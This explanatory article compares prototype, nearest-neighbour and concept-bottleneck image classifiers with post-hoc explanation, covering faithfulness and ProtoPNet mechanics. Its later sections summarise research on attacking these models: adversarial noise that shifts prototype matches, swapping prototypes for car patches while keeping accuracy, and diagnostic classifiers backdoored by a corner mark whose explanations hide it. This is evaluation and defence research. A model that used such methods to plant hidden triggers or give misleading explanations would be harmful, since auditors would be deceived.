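# Prototype, nearest-neighbour and concept-bottleneck models compared with post-hoc explanation of standard models

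## What makes a model interpretable by design?

Interpretable machine learning is the study of how people can understand the decisions of models that learn from data. The hardest models to understand are neural networks, which recognise objects in photographs, look for disease in medical scans and write text. A neural network consists of many layers of simple arithmetic, with millions or billions of numbers set automatically during training, and nobody can tell from those numbers alone why it gave a particular answer. To explain a network's decisions, researchers either build it so that each decision passes through parts a person can inspect, or train an ordinary network and work out afterwards what it did.

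### A small image classifier

An example network sorts photographs of birds into three species: cardinal, blue jay and crow. It receives each colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels as about 150,000 numbers. Most of the network, called the *backbone*, turns these into a much shorter list, called the *hidden state*. Real hidden states hold hundreds or thousands of numbers, but the one in this example holds three, which for one photograph are 2, 0 and 1.

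The last step is a *linear output layer*. For each species, it multiplies each number in the hidden state by a separate weight and adds up the results. The total is the species' *logit*, or raw score. If the weights for cardinal are 1.5, −1 and 0.5, its logit is 2 × 1.5 + 0 × (−1) + 1 × 0.5 = 3.5. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities by raising the constant *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. If the logits for blue jay and crow are 1.5 and −1, the probabilities are about 87 per cent for cardinal, 12 per cent for blue jay and 1 per cent for crow.

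This final step is easy to follow even in an ordinary network. 3 of the cardinal's 3.5 points came from the first number in the hidden state, but nobody knows what that number represents. It might be red plumage, a pointed crest, snow in the background, or some mixture of these that has no name.

### Built in or added afterwards

A model is *interpretable by design* when it computes its output using the parts shown as the explanation. Three families of design try to meet this condition. A prototype network compares the input with learned typical cases or parts, such as a hooked beak, and adds up the similarities into a score for each class. Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025), in *This looks like what?*, sum up this reasoning as "this looks like that". A nearest-neighbour model stores training examples and decides by the labels of those whose hidden states are closest to the input's.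 A concept bottleneck model first scores the input on named concepts, such as "red plumage", and then predicts from those scores.

A *post-hoc explanation* is made after training, without changing the model. One common kind is a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that most affected the output. Another is a simpler model that imitates the original. Post-hoc decomposition, the kind that matters most for language models, splits a standard network's hidden states into simpler parts in the hope that a person can name each one.

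None of the three designs makes the whole network readable. The backbone that scores how strongly a photograph shows "red plumage" is usually as opaque as any other, so a user can see the score but not how the network computed it.

### Why the stakes matter

The argument for building interpretability into a model rests mostly on high-stakes decisions, such as whether a patient has a disease, a defendant gets bail or parole, or an applicant gets credit. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) argues that machine learning developed on tasks such as handwriting recognition and online advertising, where one mistake does little harm, but that in a high-stakes decision a single false positive or false negative may be too many.

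People also use explanations for different purposes. A clinician may want to check that a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence before acting on it. In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must send the applicant its "principal reasons", and the official interpretation of the rule requires that they "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored" (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026, *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*).

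Two articles of the European Union's AI Act require transparency or explanation without prescribing a type of model. *Article 13*, as published by the European Commission, requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for the organisations that deploy them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Under the July 2026 amendment on EUR-Lex, this duty begins on 2 December 2027 for listed uses, which include credit assessment and law enforcement according to the National Law Review, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Since 2 August 2026, *Article 86*, also published by the Commission, has given people significantly affected by a decision based on a listed system the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

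### Rudin's argument and the reply

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Cynthia Rudin (2018) argued that people should use interpretable models for such decisions from the start, rather than explain black boxes. A black box here is a model that is too complicated for anyone to follow or that its owner keeps secret. The explanations Rudin criticises are separate models that reproduce most of a black box's behaviour.

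Rudin argues that if an explanation always agreed with the black box, it would compute the same thing in a form people can follow, and nobody would need the black box. An explanation that sometimes disagrees is wrong in those cases. If it matches the black box 90 per cent of the time, it is wrong about one decision in ten, and Rudin concludes that a user can then trust neither the explanation nor the black box.

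Anyone who runs both models and compares the outputs can see disagreements of that sort. Rudin's other example is more worrying because the outputs match but the reasons differ. US courts use COMPAS, a proprietary program, in bail and parole decisions to predict whether a person will be arrested after release. Most such programs use age and criminal history but not race. Because age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, an imitation model could reproduce many of the predictions with a rule based on race. A defendant would then read "you are predicted to be arrested because you are black" about a program that may never have used race as an input. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores and inferred that COMPAS itself depended on race.

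Saliency maps fail in another way, because they show where in an image the network found its evidence but not how it used that evidence. Rudin shows two maps for the same photograph of a dog, one explaining the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute", and they look almost the same.

Rudin proposes using models with a constrained form, such as a short list of rules or a comparison with known cases, and says this need not reduce accuracy. In Rudin's view, the right constraint has no all-purpose definition because what counts as readable depends on the field.

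The main reply is that explanations contain errors but can still be useful. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) observe that an explanation loses information by simplifying, so for some inputs it will differ from what the model did. A critic who looks for a counterexample will nearly always find one. Jacovi and Goldberg propose measuring how closely explanations match the model's behavior on different tasks and in different regions of input. Suppose tests showed that explanations of a bail model were wrong mainly for defendants with no criminal record. A judge could then ignore the explanations for those defendants and use them for others.

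This reply weakens the first half of Rudin's dilemma. An explanation of one decision, or of a neighbourhood of similar decisions, can be exact without replacing the model, because the model still has to handle everything else. The second half still holds in a narrower form. Someone has to know where the explanation's errors lie, and for most post-hoc methods nobody has mapped them. Even if the errors were well mapped, the defendant with no record would still have no usable explanation, which is a problem for any legal duty owed to each person individually.

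Jacovi and Goldberg apply the same scrutiny to Rudin's side, writing that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs verification like any other. Their example is attention, the mechanism by which a language model gives some words in a text more weight than others. Researchers had treated attention weights as a built-in explanation until later studies cast doubt on whether the weights reflect what drives the prediction.

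### Faithfulness, causal and semantic

The dispute is over *faithfulness*, which Jacovi and Goldberg define as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. They distinguish it from *plausibility*, which is how convincing people find the explanation. As an example, they imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore reject both human ratings and users' performance as evidence of faithfulness.

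"True reasoning process" is hard to test as it stands. A more exact version comes from Guide Labs, the developer of a language model that predicts partly from named concepts. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, start from an explanation that splits a logit ℓ into contributions φ from *n* concepts plus a residual ρ, the part that no concept accounts for:

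ℓ = φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ + ρ

They then divide faithfulness into two kinds. *Causal faithfulness* concerns the numbers, and it has three requirements. The concept variables must be part of the computation that produces the output. The contributions must predict, within a stated tolerance, how much the logit will move when someone changes a variable. The change must also be of a kind that training prepared the model for. Otherwise, a test that blanks out a bird's beak may only measure how the network responds to photographs with parts missing.

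*Semantic faithfulness* requires that the label a person reads on each variable correctly describe what the variable encodes. Together, the labelled variables must account for at least a stated share of the prediction, and the rest must be reported.

An explanation can pass the causal test but fail the semantic one. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a variable labelled "sports" that also carries hidden information about gender. In a model that screens job applications, this variable might add 1.5 to the logit for "invite to interview" for one male applicant. Setting the variable to zero would lower the logit by exactly 1.5, matching the explanation. But if the variable is also higher for men than for women with the same sporting record, part of the 1.5 comes from his gender. An auditor who reads "sports: +1.5" would see the correct effect under a misleading label. Researchers call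 this fault *leakage*.

The small bird classifier fits the same scheme. Its output layer splits the cardinal's logit exactly into 3, 0 and 0.5, and those figures correctly predict the effect of slightly changing one of the three numbers. However, none of the numbers has a label. Designers can therefore get much of causal faithfulness from simple arithmetic in the last layer, but they need evidence to establish semantic faithfulness, because it depends on what the variables came to represent during training.

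Madsen and colleagues wrote these conditions with their own architecture in view, so their model should be expected to do well on them. Their definition covers only particular questions about particular variables, and they do not claim that people can understand the whole model. They grant that post-hoc methods can succeed in principle, but object that standard training does nothing to guarantee it. For instance, a simple classifier trained on a model's hidden states may predict gender with high accuracy, which shows that the information is present but not that the model uses it.

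### Tests that disagree

Even with a definition of faithfulness, different ways of measuring it can contradict each other. Shanklin and colleagues compared three established measures for explanations that highlight or score parts of an input, and proved that any two of them can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. *Sufficiency* is how much of the model's score is lost when only the highlighted parts are kept, so smaller is better. *Comprehensiveness* is how much the score drops when the highlighted parts are deleted, so larger is better. *Infidelity* is the average squared gap, over random changes to the input, between the change in score that the explanation predicts and the change that occurs.

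In a hypothetical example, the bird classifier gives a photograph a 0.9 probability of being a cardinal. One explanation of this prediction highlights the beak, and another highlights the crest.

| Part highlighted | Probability with only this part kept | Probability with only this part deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Beak | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Crest | 0.5 | 0.7 |

The beak is the better explanation by sufficiency, since keeping only the beak loses 0.3 and keeping only the crest loses 0.4. The crest is better by comprehensiveness, since deleting it loses 0.2 and deleting the beak loses 0.1. Both sets of measurements are correct. The two criteria can disagree in this way when the wings carry much the same information as the beak, so that the network can do without the beak if it still has the wings.

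Shanklin and colleagues trace the conflict to ambiguity in the explanations themselves. A highlighted beak could mean that the beak is enough for the prediction or that the prediction depends on the beak, and each claim needs its own test. They think the use of an explanation can narrow the choice. For example, a refused borrower who wants to know where the application fell short has more reason to ask how the score changes when the named factors change than what the score would be if the lender knew only those factors. Their analysis covers only highlighted and scored inputs, but a picture of a prototype or the name of a concept can also be read in more than one way, so a fair test of either must first specify which reading is meant.

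## How does a prototype network reach a decision?

*Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2017) describes an early prototype network in which each prototype stood for a whole image. For one task, reading handwritten digits, an *autoencoder*, a pair of networks that learn to compress an input and then rebuild it, reduced each image from 784 pixels to 40 numbers. The 15 prototypes were also lists of 40 numbers, so the decoder, the network that rebuilds the input, could turn each one into a picture.

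To classify a digit, the network computed the squared distance between the image's 40 numbers and those of each prototype. A linear output layer then turned the 15 distances into a logit for each digit. The layer's most important weights were negative. The prototype that decoded to a picture of a zero had a weight of −25.66 for the class "0", so the farther an image was from that prototype, the lower its logit for "0".

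Training for accuracy alone does not push prototypes to resemble real digits. Li and colleagues therefore added two penalties to the usual ones for misclassification and poor reconstruction. One was the average squared distance from each prototype to the nearest training example, and the other was the average squared distance from each training example to the nearest prototype. When they dropped the first penalty in a test on pictures of cars, the decoded prototypes no longer looked like real images. When they dropped the second, some prototypes came out nearly alike. Even with both penalties, a prototype's appearance did not always reflect its role. One digit prototype looked like a 2, but its most negative weight was for "7".

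### ProtoPNet, from patches to logits

The decoder failed to produce realistic pictures when trained on natural photographs, and a whole-image prototype cannot show which part of a bird mattered. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) solved both problems with the prototypical part network, or ProtoPNet, which has no decoder and in which each prototype stands for a part of an image. Most later designs modify ProtoPNet.

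The backbone turns a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into a grid of 7 by 7 vectors. Each of these 49 vectors is the hidden state for one position in the photograph, usually called a *patch*. A prototype is a vector of the same length that belongs to one class. Chen and colleagues gave 10 prototypes to each of the 200 bird species in a dataset, or 2,000 in all.

For each prototype *p*, the network computes the squared distance to every patch vector *z*, which is the sum of the squared differences between their entries:

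d² = ‖z − p‖²

It converts each squared distance into a similarity score, using the natural logarithm and a small constant ε:

s = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

The network keeps only the highest of the 49 similarities, which measures how strongly the part appears anywhere in the photograph. With ε = 0.0001, a perfect match scores 9.21. The score falls steeply as the distance grows, to 2.40 at a squared distance of 0.1 and 0.22 at 4.

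Finally, a linear output layer turns the similarities into logits. Suppose a network with two classes and three prototypes receives a photograph of a cardinal:

| Prototype | Its class | Smallest squared distance | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red crest | Cardinal | 0.1 | 2.40 |
| Snowy branch | Cardinal | 1 | 0.69 |
| Barred wing | Blue jay | 4 | 0.22 |

If each prototype has a weight of 1 for its own class and 0 for the other, the logits are 2.40 + 0.69 = 3.09 for cardinal and 0.22 for blue jay, which gives cardinal a probability of about 95 per cent. The explanation is the same sum with a picture beside each term, so a user can check the arithmetic and see that some of the evidence for "cardinal" was snow. Nobody specifies which parts of a bird the network should use, so a prototype can represent the background if that helps to separate the classes.

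### Training in three stages

In the first stage, Chen and colleagues train the backbone and the prototypes together and hold the last layer fixed, with a weight of 1 from each prototype to its own class and −0.5 to every other class. With these weights, the photograph above would score 2.40 + 0.69 − 0.5 × 0.22 = 2.98 for cardinal and 0.22 − 0.5 × (2.40 + 0.69) = −1.32 for blue jay. Training minimises

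classification loss + λ₁ · Clst + λ₂ · Sep

where λ₁ and λ₂ set the importance of the two extra terms:

Clst = average over training images of the smallest d² between any patch and any prototype of the image's own class

Sep = −(average over training images of the smallest d² between any patch and any prototype of another class)

For the cardinal photograph, the cluster cost (Clst) is 0.1 and the separation cost (Sep) is −4. Lowering Clst pulls at least one patch towards a prototype of the correct class. Lowering Sep pushes all patches away from the prototypes of other classes, which discourages prototypes for features that several species share.

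The second stage is *projection*, which replaces each prototype with the nearest patch vector from any training image of the same class. The prototype then equals the hidden state of a real patch, so it can be illustrated with the photograph that contains the patch. To choose which part of the photograph to display, ProtoPNet enlarges the 7 by 7 similarity map to full size and draws the smallest rectangle around the 5 per cent of pixels with the highest similarity. Projection identifies only the photograph the vector came from, and does not guarantee that the rectangle contains what the vector encodes.

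The third stage trains only the last layer and keeps everything else fixed. It minimises the classification loss plus λ times the sum of the absolute values of the weights between prototypes and classes other than their own. This problem is *convex*, so training cannot get stuck in a minimum that is not the lowest one. Chen and colleagues included the penalty to push these weights, which began at −0.5, towards zero, because they wanted few explanations of the form "this is a cardinal because it does not look like a blue jay". The three stages can be repeated several times.

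### What projection guarantees

Projection changes the prototypes after the network has learned to use them, so it could change predictions. Chen and colleagues prove a limit on the damage for a photograph that the network classified correctly beforehand. For each prototype, let *z* be the closest patch vector in that photograph. The theorem assumes that:

- *z* is still the closest patch after projection;
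- every class has the same number of prototypes, *m*;
- the last-layer weights are exactly 1 for a prototype's own class and 0 for the others;
- for some number δ between 0 and 1, each prototype of the correct class starts within √(1 − δ) of *z* and moves by at most √(1 + δ) − 1 times its starting distance from *z*;
- each prototype of a wrong class moves by at most θ times its starting distance from *z*, less √ε, where θ is the smaller of √(1 + δ) − 1 and 1 − 1/√(2 − δ).

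Then the correct logit falls by at most

Δ = m · log((1 + δ)(2 − δ))

and no other logit rises by more than Δ. If the top two logits were at least 2Δ apart, the prediction stays the same.

This guarantee is weak because the product (1 + δ)(2 − δ) always lies between 2 and 2.25, so with 10 prototypes per class Δ is at least 6.9, however little the prototypes move. The theorem therefore covers only confident predictions, where the top two logits are about 14 or more apart. A network can reach such a gap when many prototypes match closely. The assumption about weights also fails when the procedure first projects the prototypes, because the weights to other classes are then still −0.5.

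The effect of projection depends on how close training has already brought the prototypes to real patches. In a tree-shaped variant described below, projection moved the prototypes by an average of 0.002, and accuracy on birds stayed at 82.2 per cent. By contrast, Ma, Donnelly and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Image Classification with Adaptive Prototype-based Vision Transformers*, report that ProtoPFormer omits projection because it reduced accuracy. They object that the prototypes are then arbitrary vectors, and that showing the training patch nearest to a prototype explains little because the two may be far apart.

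### Parts that move or change shape

*Beyond L₂* (2026) gives a general form for this family of models, in which the model finds each prototype's highest similarity to any patch, then passes these similarities through a linear layer. Many variants keep this form but change what counts as a part.

A ProtoPNet prototype can cover several neighbouring positions, but only in a rigid rectangle. If a bird turns its head, the beak and eye may no longer line up with the prototype's. *Deformable ProtoPNet* (Donnelly, Barnett and Chen, 2021) divides each prototype into four or nine small parts that can move separately. An extra function uses the image's patch vectors to predict how far to move each part. The model then compares each part with the image at its new position and adds up the similarity scores. It rescales all vectors to the same length and measures similarity by the angle between them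 rather than the distance.

Predicted shifts are often fractions of a grid step, which makes them a poor fit for a *vision transformer*. This kind of network first cuts the image into patches and represents each with a separate vector, called a token. Ma and colleagues designed ProtoViT for these networks. Each prototype has up to four sub-prototypes, which the model matches to tokens one at a time. It picks the most similar pair of sub-prototype and token, sets both aside, and looks for the next most similar pair among the tokens next to the one it just used. The parts can therefore form an irregular shape but cannot scatter across the image.

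Some features need fewer than four parts, so ProtoViT learns which sub-prototypes to drop. It then rescales the total similarity to keep prototypes of different sizes comparable. If the three remaining parts have similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, their sum of 2.4 becomes 2.4 × 4/3 = 3.2. ProtoViT keeps the projection step, so each part still corresponds to a real training token. However, attention mixes information from the whole image into every token, so a token may encode something outside its own patch. Ma and colleagues acknowledge this and note that deep convolutional backbones, which ProtoPNet uses, have the same problem.

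PCMNet, introduced in *Beyond Patches* (Alehdaghi, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026), learns to divide an image into parts instead of using fixed patches. It assigns each position in the image to a part, such as a car's lights or grille, or to a leftover region, then averages the features within each part. During training, a clustering algorithm groups these averages separately for each class and part, and the centre of each group becomes a concept, such as square lights. The model scores a new image by its similarity to each centre, and a linear layer with few non-zero weights combines the scores.

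This linear layer also receives features from the leftover region, which match no prototype:

logits = W₁ · (concept scores) + W₂ · (leftover features) + constant

The second term is a residual that Alehdaghi and colleagues include to keep useful details that the classes do not share. An explanation that lists only the concepts therefore omits part of each logit. The penalty that keeps W₁ sparse does not apply to W₂.

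### Other ways to combine the evidence

A user would have to check 2,000 similarities to follow one ProtoPNet decision in full. *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition* (Nauta, van Bree and Seifert, 2020) replaces the linear layer with a decision tree, called ProtoTree. Each branching point holds one prototype. If the image's closest patch is at distance *d* (not squared) from the prototype, the image goes right with probability e^(−d) and otherwise goes left. Each end point, or leaf, holds learned class probabilities.

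For example, an image at distance 0.1 from the first prototype goes right with probability 0.90. If its distance from the next prototype is 2, it goes left with probability 0.86. The leaf at the end of that path gets a weight of 0.90 × 0.86 = 0.78, and the model's prediction is the weighted average over all leaves. Going left means a part is absent, so a tree can use missing features as evidence.

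After training, Nauta and colleagues cut off branches whose leaves barely favour any class. For the bird dataset, this reduced the number of prototypes from 511 to about 202. Following only the most probable path then used about eight prototypes per image and gave the same answer as the full weighted average 99.9 per cent of the time. The drawback of such short paths is that the prototypes near the top, which must divide all 200 species into two groups, are sometimes hard to interpret.

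Letting classes share prototypes also shortens explanations. For example, the many species that have a black wing can share one prototype for it. ProtoPool, which *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) describes, gives each class a few slots and learns which prototype from a common pool should fill each slot. It also subtracts a prototype's average similarity across the image from its highest similarity, so a prototype that matches everywhere gets a low score.

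A shared prototype can still have more than one meaning. *PIP-Net* (Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a class whose images contain either a sun or a dog. ProtoPNet's cluster cost rewards any prototype that is close to images of the class, so a single prototype could represent both. PIP-Net addresses this before it learns any classes. It makes two altered copies of each image, for instance with different colours, and trains the backbone to assign matching patches to the same prototype. A second cost requires every prototype to appear somewhere in each batch of images, because otherwise the network could assign every patch to one prototype.

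At each position, PIP-Net's backbone produces a probability for each prototype, without using stored prototype vectors. The probabilities at each position add up to 1. A prototype's presence score is its highest probability across all positions. Each class score is a weighted sum of the presence scores, and the weights cannot be negative. If no relevant prototype is present, every class scores close to zero and the model can decline to answer. Nauta and colleagues tested this with a model for cat and dog breeds. With thresholds that accepted 95 per cent of pet photographs, the model accepted 0.9 per cent of car photographs and 12.9 per cent of bird photographs.

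PIP-Net also has no projection step, because it stores no vectors to project. According to *Personalized Interpretability* (2025), it shows the user each prototype as the ten training patches that activate it most. These patches are chosen after training to illustrate the prototype and, unlike its presence score, are not part of the computation.

In *A Robust Prototype-Based Network with Interpretable RBF Classifier Foundations*, Saralajew, Rana and colleagues criticise the linear layer because, when its weights have no upper limit, a weak match with a large weight can count for more than a close match with a small one. In a PIP-Net trained on birds, they found an average weight of 14.1 for blue jay and 8.7 for green jay, so equally good matches would tend to add more to the blue jay score. Describing such a model as "this looks like that" would be misleading if the best match did not decide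 the outcome.

Their 2025 alternative uses probabilities throughout. For each class and prototype *k*, it learns an importance *b*ₖ, with the importances for a class adding up to 1, and a probability *r*ₖ that the class requires the prototype to be present. If *d*ₖ is the probability that the image contains the prototype, the class score is

Σₖ bₖ · [rₖ · dₖ + (1 − rₖ) · (1 − dₖ)]

Suppose the class "cardinal" requires a red crest, with importance 0.6, and the absence of a barred wing, with importance 0.4. An image with detection probabilities of 0.9 for the crest and 0.2 for the barred wing scores 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.86. The score always lies between 0 and 1, and a user can see directly how a missing part counts as evidence. The backbone still determines the detection probabilities, so Saralajew and colleagues call deep prototype networks at best "partially interpretable".

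*OPAL* (2026) simplifies training by replacing the separate stages with one. Its prototypes are orthonormal, meaning they are vectors of length 1 at right angles to one another, so no two can be duplicates.

### Deleting and forbidding prototypes

Because the prototypes are part of the computation, a person who finds a bad one can remove it. Suppose the small network above receives a photograph of a blue jay on a snowy branch, with similarities of 0.22 to the red crest, 2.40 to the snowy branch and 0.69 to the barred wing. The logits are 2.62 for cardinal and 0.69 for blue jay, so the network wrongly predicts cardinal. Setting the snow prototype's weights to zero reduces the cardinal logit to 0.22, and the prediction changes to blue jay. The network still classifies the earlier photograph of a cardinal correctly, with logits of 2.40 for cardinal and 0.22 for blue jay. The designer can then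 rerun the last stage of training to rebalance the remaining weights.

Real networks learn such shortcuts too. Nauta, van Bree and Seifert found a ProtoTree that used a green leaf to tell a gray catbird from a black tern, because the terns in the training photographs usually had sky or water behind them. Removing a prototype from a tree is harder than removing one from a linear layer, because every image that reaches that point must still go down one branch or the other. Nauta and colleagues suggest that a person could replace the prototype with a better patch. For ProtoPNet, Chen and colleagues automated some of the cleaning by removing prototypes whose nearest training patches come from a mixture of classes, since these usually show background.

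Deleting a prototype removes only one way for the snow to affect the output. The backbone still encodes the snow, and a vector centred on the bird's crest may carry some of that information. If training continues, another prototype may also come to match the same background. ProtoPDebug, a method for correcting these networks, therefore lets a person mark a pattern as forbidden. It then trains the network further, with a penalty whenever a prototype of that class responds strongly to the marked patches.

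Retraining takes time and may not produce the result the user wanted. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025) aims to let users edit a model in real time by drawing on a Rashomon set, a collection of models that fit the training data about equally well. A user who rejects a prototype can switch to a model in the set that does not use it.

Elhadri and colleagues also describe an approach that trains a separate model on people's preferences and uses it to reweight, reselect and retrain the prototypes. They point out that human feedback works poorly when a prototype mixes several concepts, because a person cannot sensibly keep or delete it as a whole. *Personalized Interpretability* addresses this problem in PIP-Net with a method called YoursProtoP, which splits a mixed prototype into its separate concepts. In one example, a prototype combines throats and heads of different colours,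 and after a split a user could keep the throats and delete the heads.

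## Do the displayed prototypes match what the network uses?

People decide whether to keep or delete a prototype by looking at its picture. Suppose ProtoPNet shows the crest in a new photograph beside a crest from a training photograph and reports a high similarity. This explanation contains two claims. The first is that the two patches are close together in the network's hidden space, which is true by construction because the network computed the distance and used it in the logit. The second is that the network matched the patches because of the visual resemblance a person sees between them.

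Two patches can have close vectors without looking alike to a person, because training never compares the network's distances with human judgements. The backbone learns whatever features separate the classes. Two vectors may be close because both patches are red, both photographs are slightly blurred, or both birds have long tails outside the patch. The user sees only the two crops and has to guess which feature made the vectors close.

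### Noise and compression

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) argued in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* that people can understand a ProtoPNet explanation only if the network scores patches as similar exactly when they look similar to a person. They tested both directions of this match on ProtoPNets trained on CUB, the 200-species bird dataset used in most of this research.

Researchers looked for patches that match a prototype for the network but not for a person. They added faint noise to photographs, changing no colour value by more than 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. They chose the noise to lower a prototype's similarity to the patch it had matched and raise its similarity to another patch. In one example, a prototype of a bird's head then matched the bird's stomach more strongly than it had matched the head. The photograph looked the same to a person, and the network still classified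 the species correctly.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested this on 200 photographs, trying to move the five most similar prototypes in each. They moved at least one of the five in 99.5 per cent of photographs with one backbone and 93.0 per cent with another. Training the networks on images with similar noise reduced these rates to 34.0 and 27.0 per cent, but accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 75.8 to 56.3 per cent and from 79.6 to 58.8 per cent.

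The second experiment matters more in practice, because noise like this does not occur by accident. Hoffmann and colleagues applied strong JPEG compression, which leaves marks that people barely notice, to all the images of 100 randomly chosen species. This imitates a dataset collected from several sources, such as hospitals with different scanners. After training, the networks classified about 80 to 82 per cent of test images correctly when images of the same species were compressed, but only 45 to 50 per cent when none were. The networks had learned to use the compression marks as evidence for the species, but the explanations still showed pairs of similar-looking bird parts and did not indicate the marks.

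In this case the problem was easy to repair. When Hoffmann and colleagues compressed training images at random, regardless of species, accuracy was between 74 and 78 per cent on both test sets, and the similarity scores became more stable, though not completely so. However, a designer can only use this repair for disturbances that someone has thought of.

### The area behind a patch

A picture can also mislead about where the evidence is. The *receptive field* of a patch vector is the set of pixels that can affect it. Each layer of a convolutional backbone combines neighbouring positions, so the field grows with depth. In *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks*, Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2023) found that the field covers the whole photograph on average in most of the networks used for ProtoPNet and its successors, and that the smallest average was about 70 per cent. Yet ProtoPNet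 draws its rectangle around the top 5 per cent of pixels, which in a photograph of 224 by 224 is about the area of a 50 by 50 square.

Placing the rectangle by stretching the similarity map over the photograph also assumes that the top left vector describes the top left corner, but Carmichael and colleagues point out that the architecture determines which pixels a vector depends on.

The PixPNet model uses an algorithm to trace the exact receptive field of every vector, and its new map gives each pixel the highest similarity of any vector that depends on that pixel. It also takes the vectors from an earlier layer of the backbone, so that their receptive fields are small enough to show a part of a bird.

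They tested the maps by starting with an image of random pixels and restoring the photograph's pixels in the order given by the map, until the prototype's similarity returned to its original value. The fewer pixels this took, the better the map. The table shows results for four of the ten backbones they tried, in per cent.

| Average receptive field | Accuracy on birds | Pixels needed, new map | Pixels needed, stretched map |
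|---|---|---|---|
| 9.7 | 75.3 | 13.0 | 84.1 |
| 22.8 | 77.1 | 21.4 | 99.9 |
| 52.5 | 79.8 | 32.0 | 55.5 |
| 70.4 | 80.1 | 43.4 | 92.9 |

The new map was better for every backbone. However, small receptive fields reduce accuracy. The most accurate PixPNet reached 81.8 per cent, but its receptive field covers the whole photograph, so its prototypes no longer correspond to parts. A receptive field also shows only which pixels could have affected a vector, not which ones did.

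In *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) tested whether pixels outside the rectangle affect a prototype's similarity score. For each test photograph, they took the prototype with the highest similarity and altered only the pixels outside its rectangle to lower that similarity as far as possible. The similarity would not change if the rectangle contained everything the prototype responded to, but in one example it fell by 75 per cent.

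Of the four architectures Sacha and colleagues compared, ProtoPNet did worst on most measures and TesNet did best. TesNet scores a patch by projecting its vector onto the prototype instead of measuring the distance between them. The researchers think this scoring method explains TesNet's robustness, because removing its special training penalties made little difference.

Their fix trains the network to ignore what lies outside the rectangle. The network processes each training photograph twice, the second time with everything outside one prototype's active region masked. A penalty applies if the two similarity maps differ. They also cover random rectangles in the training images with grey or noise. The combination improved the measures for all four architectures, most for ProtoPNet and least for ProtoPool. The second pass lengthened training by about 40 per cent. The penalty discourages outside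 influence but doesn't rule it out.

### Birds explained with cars

Projecting prototypes onto real training patches should tie each one to something recognisable. Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, tested this on ProtoViT models that classified birds. They replaced every prototype with the most similar vector from a set of car photographs, then trained the models a little further.

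With the best backbone, accuracy fell only from 87.2 to 85.7 per cent. With the other two, it fell from 86.1 to 83.6 and from 84.5 to 77.8 per cent. The altered models recognised birds but explained their decisions with images of cars. One identified a least auklet, a small seabird, mainly because its eye matched a headlight, with a similarity of 3.23 out of a possible 4. Many other matches, such as blue plumage with blue paintwork, seemed to depend on colour.

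Baniecki and Biecek conclude that prototype networks are "at most explainable, but uninterpretable". The experiment directly supports a narrower conclusion, that high accuracy is not evidence that the prototypes are meaningful. A ProtoViT for birds has 2,000 prototypes, so its last layer receives 2,000 measurements of each photograph. Together, these measurements may distinguish the species even if none of the reference patches is related to birds.

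A user would notice headlights at once, but the same attack is harder to spot when it uses photographs of 13 bird species that are not in the dataset. With these photographs, the best backbone reached 85.6 per cent, and its explanations showed plausible bird parts from the added species.

The attacker needs full access to the model, and the method does not work on PIP-Net, which stores no vectors to replace. However, Baniecki and Biecek trained PIP-Net medical classifiers to change their diagnosis when a small mark appeared in a corner of the image, and the explanation often showed no sign of the mark.

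### How many prototypes guarantee a prediction?

Even if every picture were accurate, a user would normally see only the strongest matches, typically ten. In *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025) asked whether those matches are enough to determine the prediction. An *abductive explanation* is a set of facts about an input such that every input sharing them gets the same prediction. In an abductive latent explanation, the facts are similarities between patches and prototypes.

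Their example is a network with five prototypes that tells emperor penguins from royal penguins:

| Prototype | Similarity | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor's beak | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Emperor's yellow neck patch | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| Black back and white belly | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| Royal's beak | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Royal's yellow crest | 2 | 0 | 15 |

The logits are 47 for emperor and 115 for royal, so the network predicts a royal penguin. An explanation that shows only the best match would show the royal's beak, with a similarity of 8. Another photograph, with similarities of 6, 7, 1, 8 and 2, also has the royal's beak as its best match at 8, but its logits are 137 for emperor and 115 for royal. The network therefore predicts an emperor penguin, even though the explanation would be the same.

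Adding the second-best match, the neck patch at 3, solves the problem. Every unlisted similarity must now lie between 0 and 3. The worst case for the royal penguin is 3 for the emperor's beak, 3 for the back and belly, and 0 for the crest. The logits would then be 81 for emperor and 95 for royal, so the prediction holds whatever the unlisted values are. The neck patch is evidence for the emperor, but listing it limits how much other evidence for the emperor the explanation could be leaving out.

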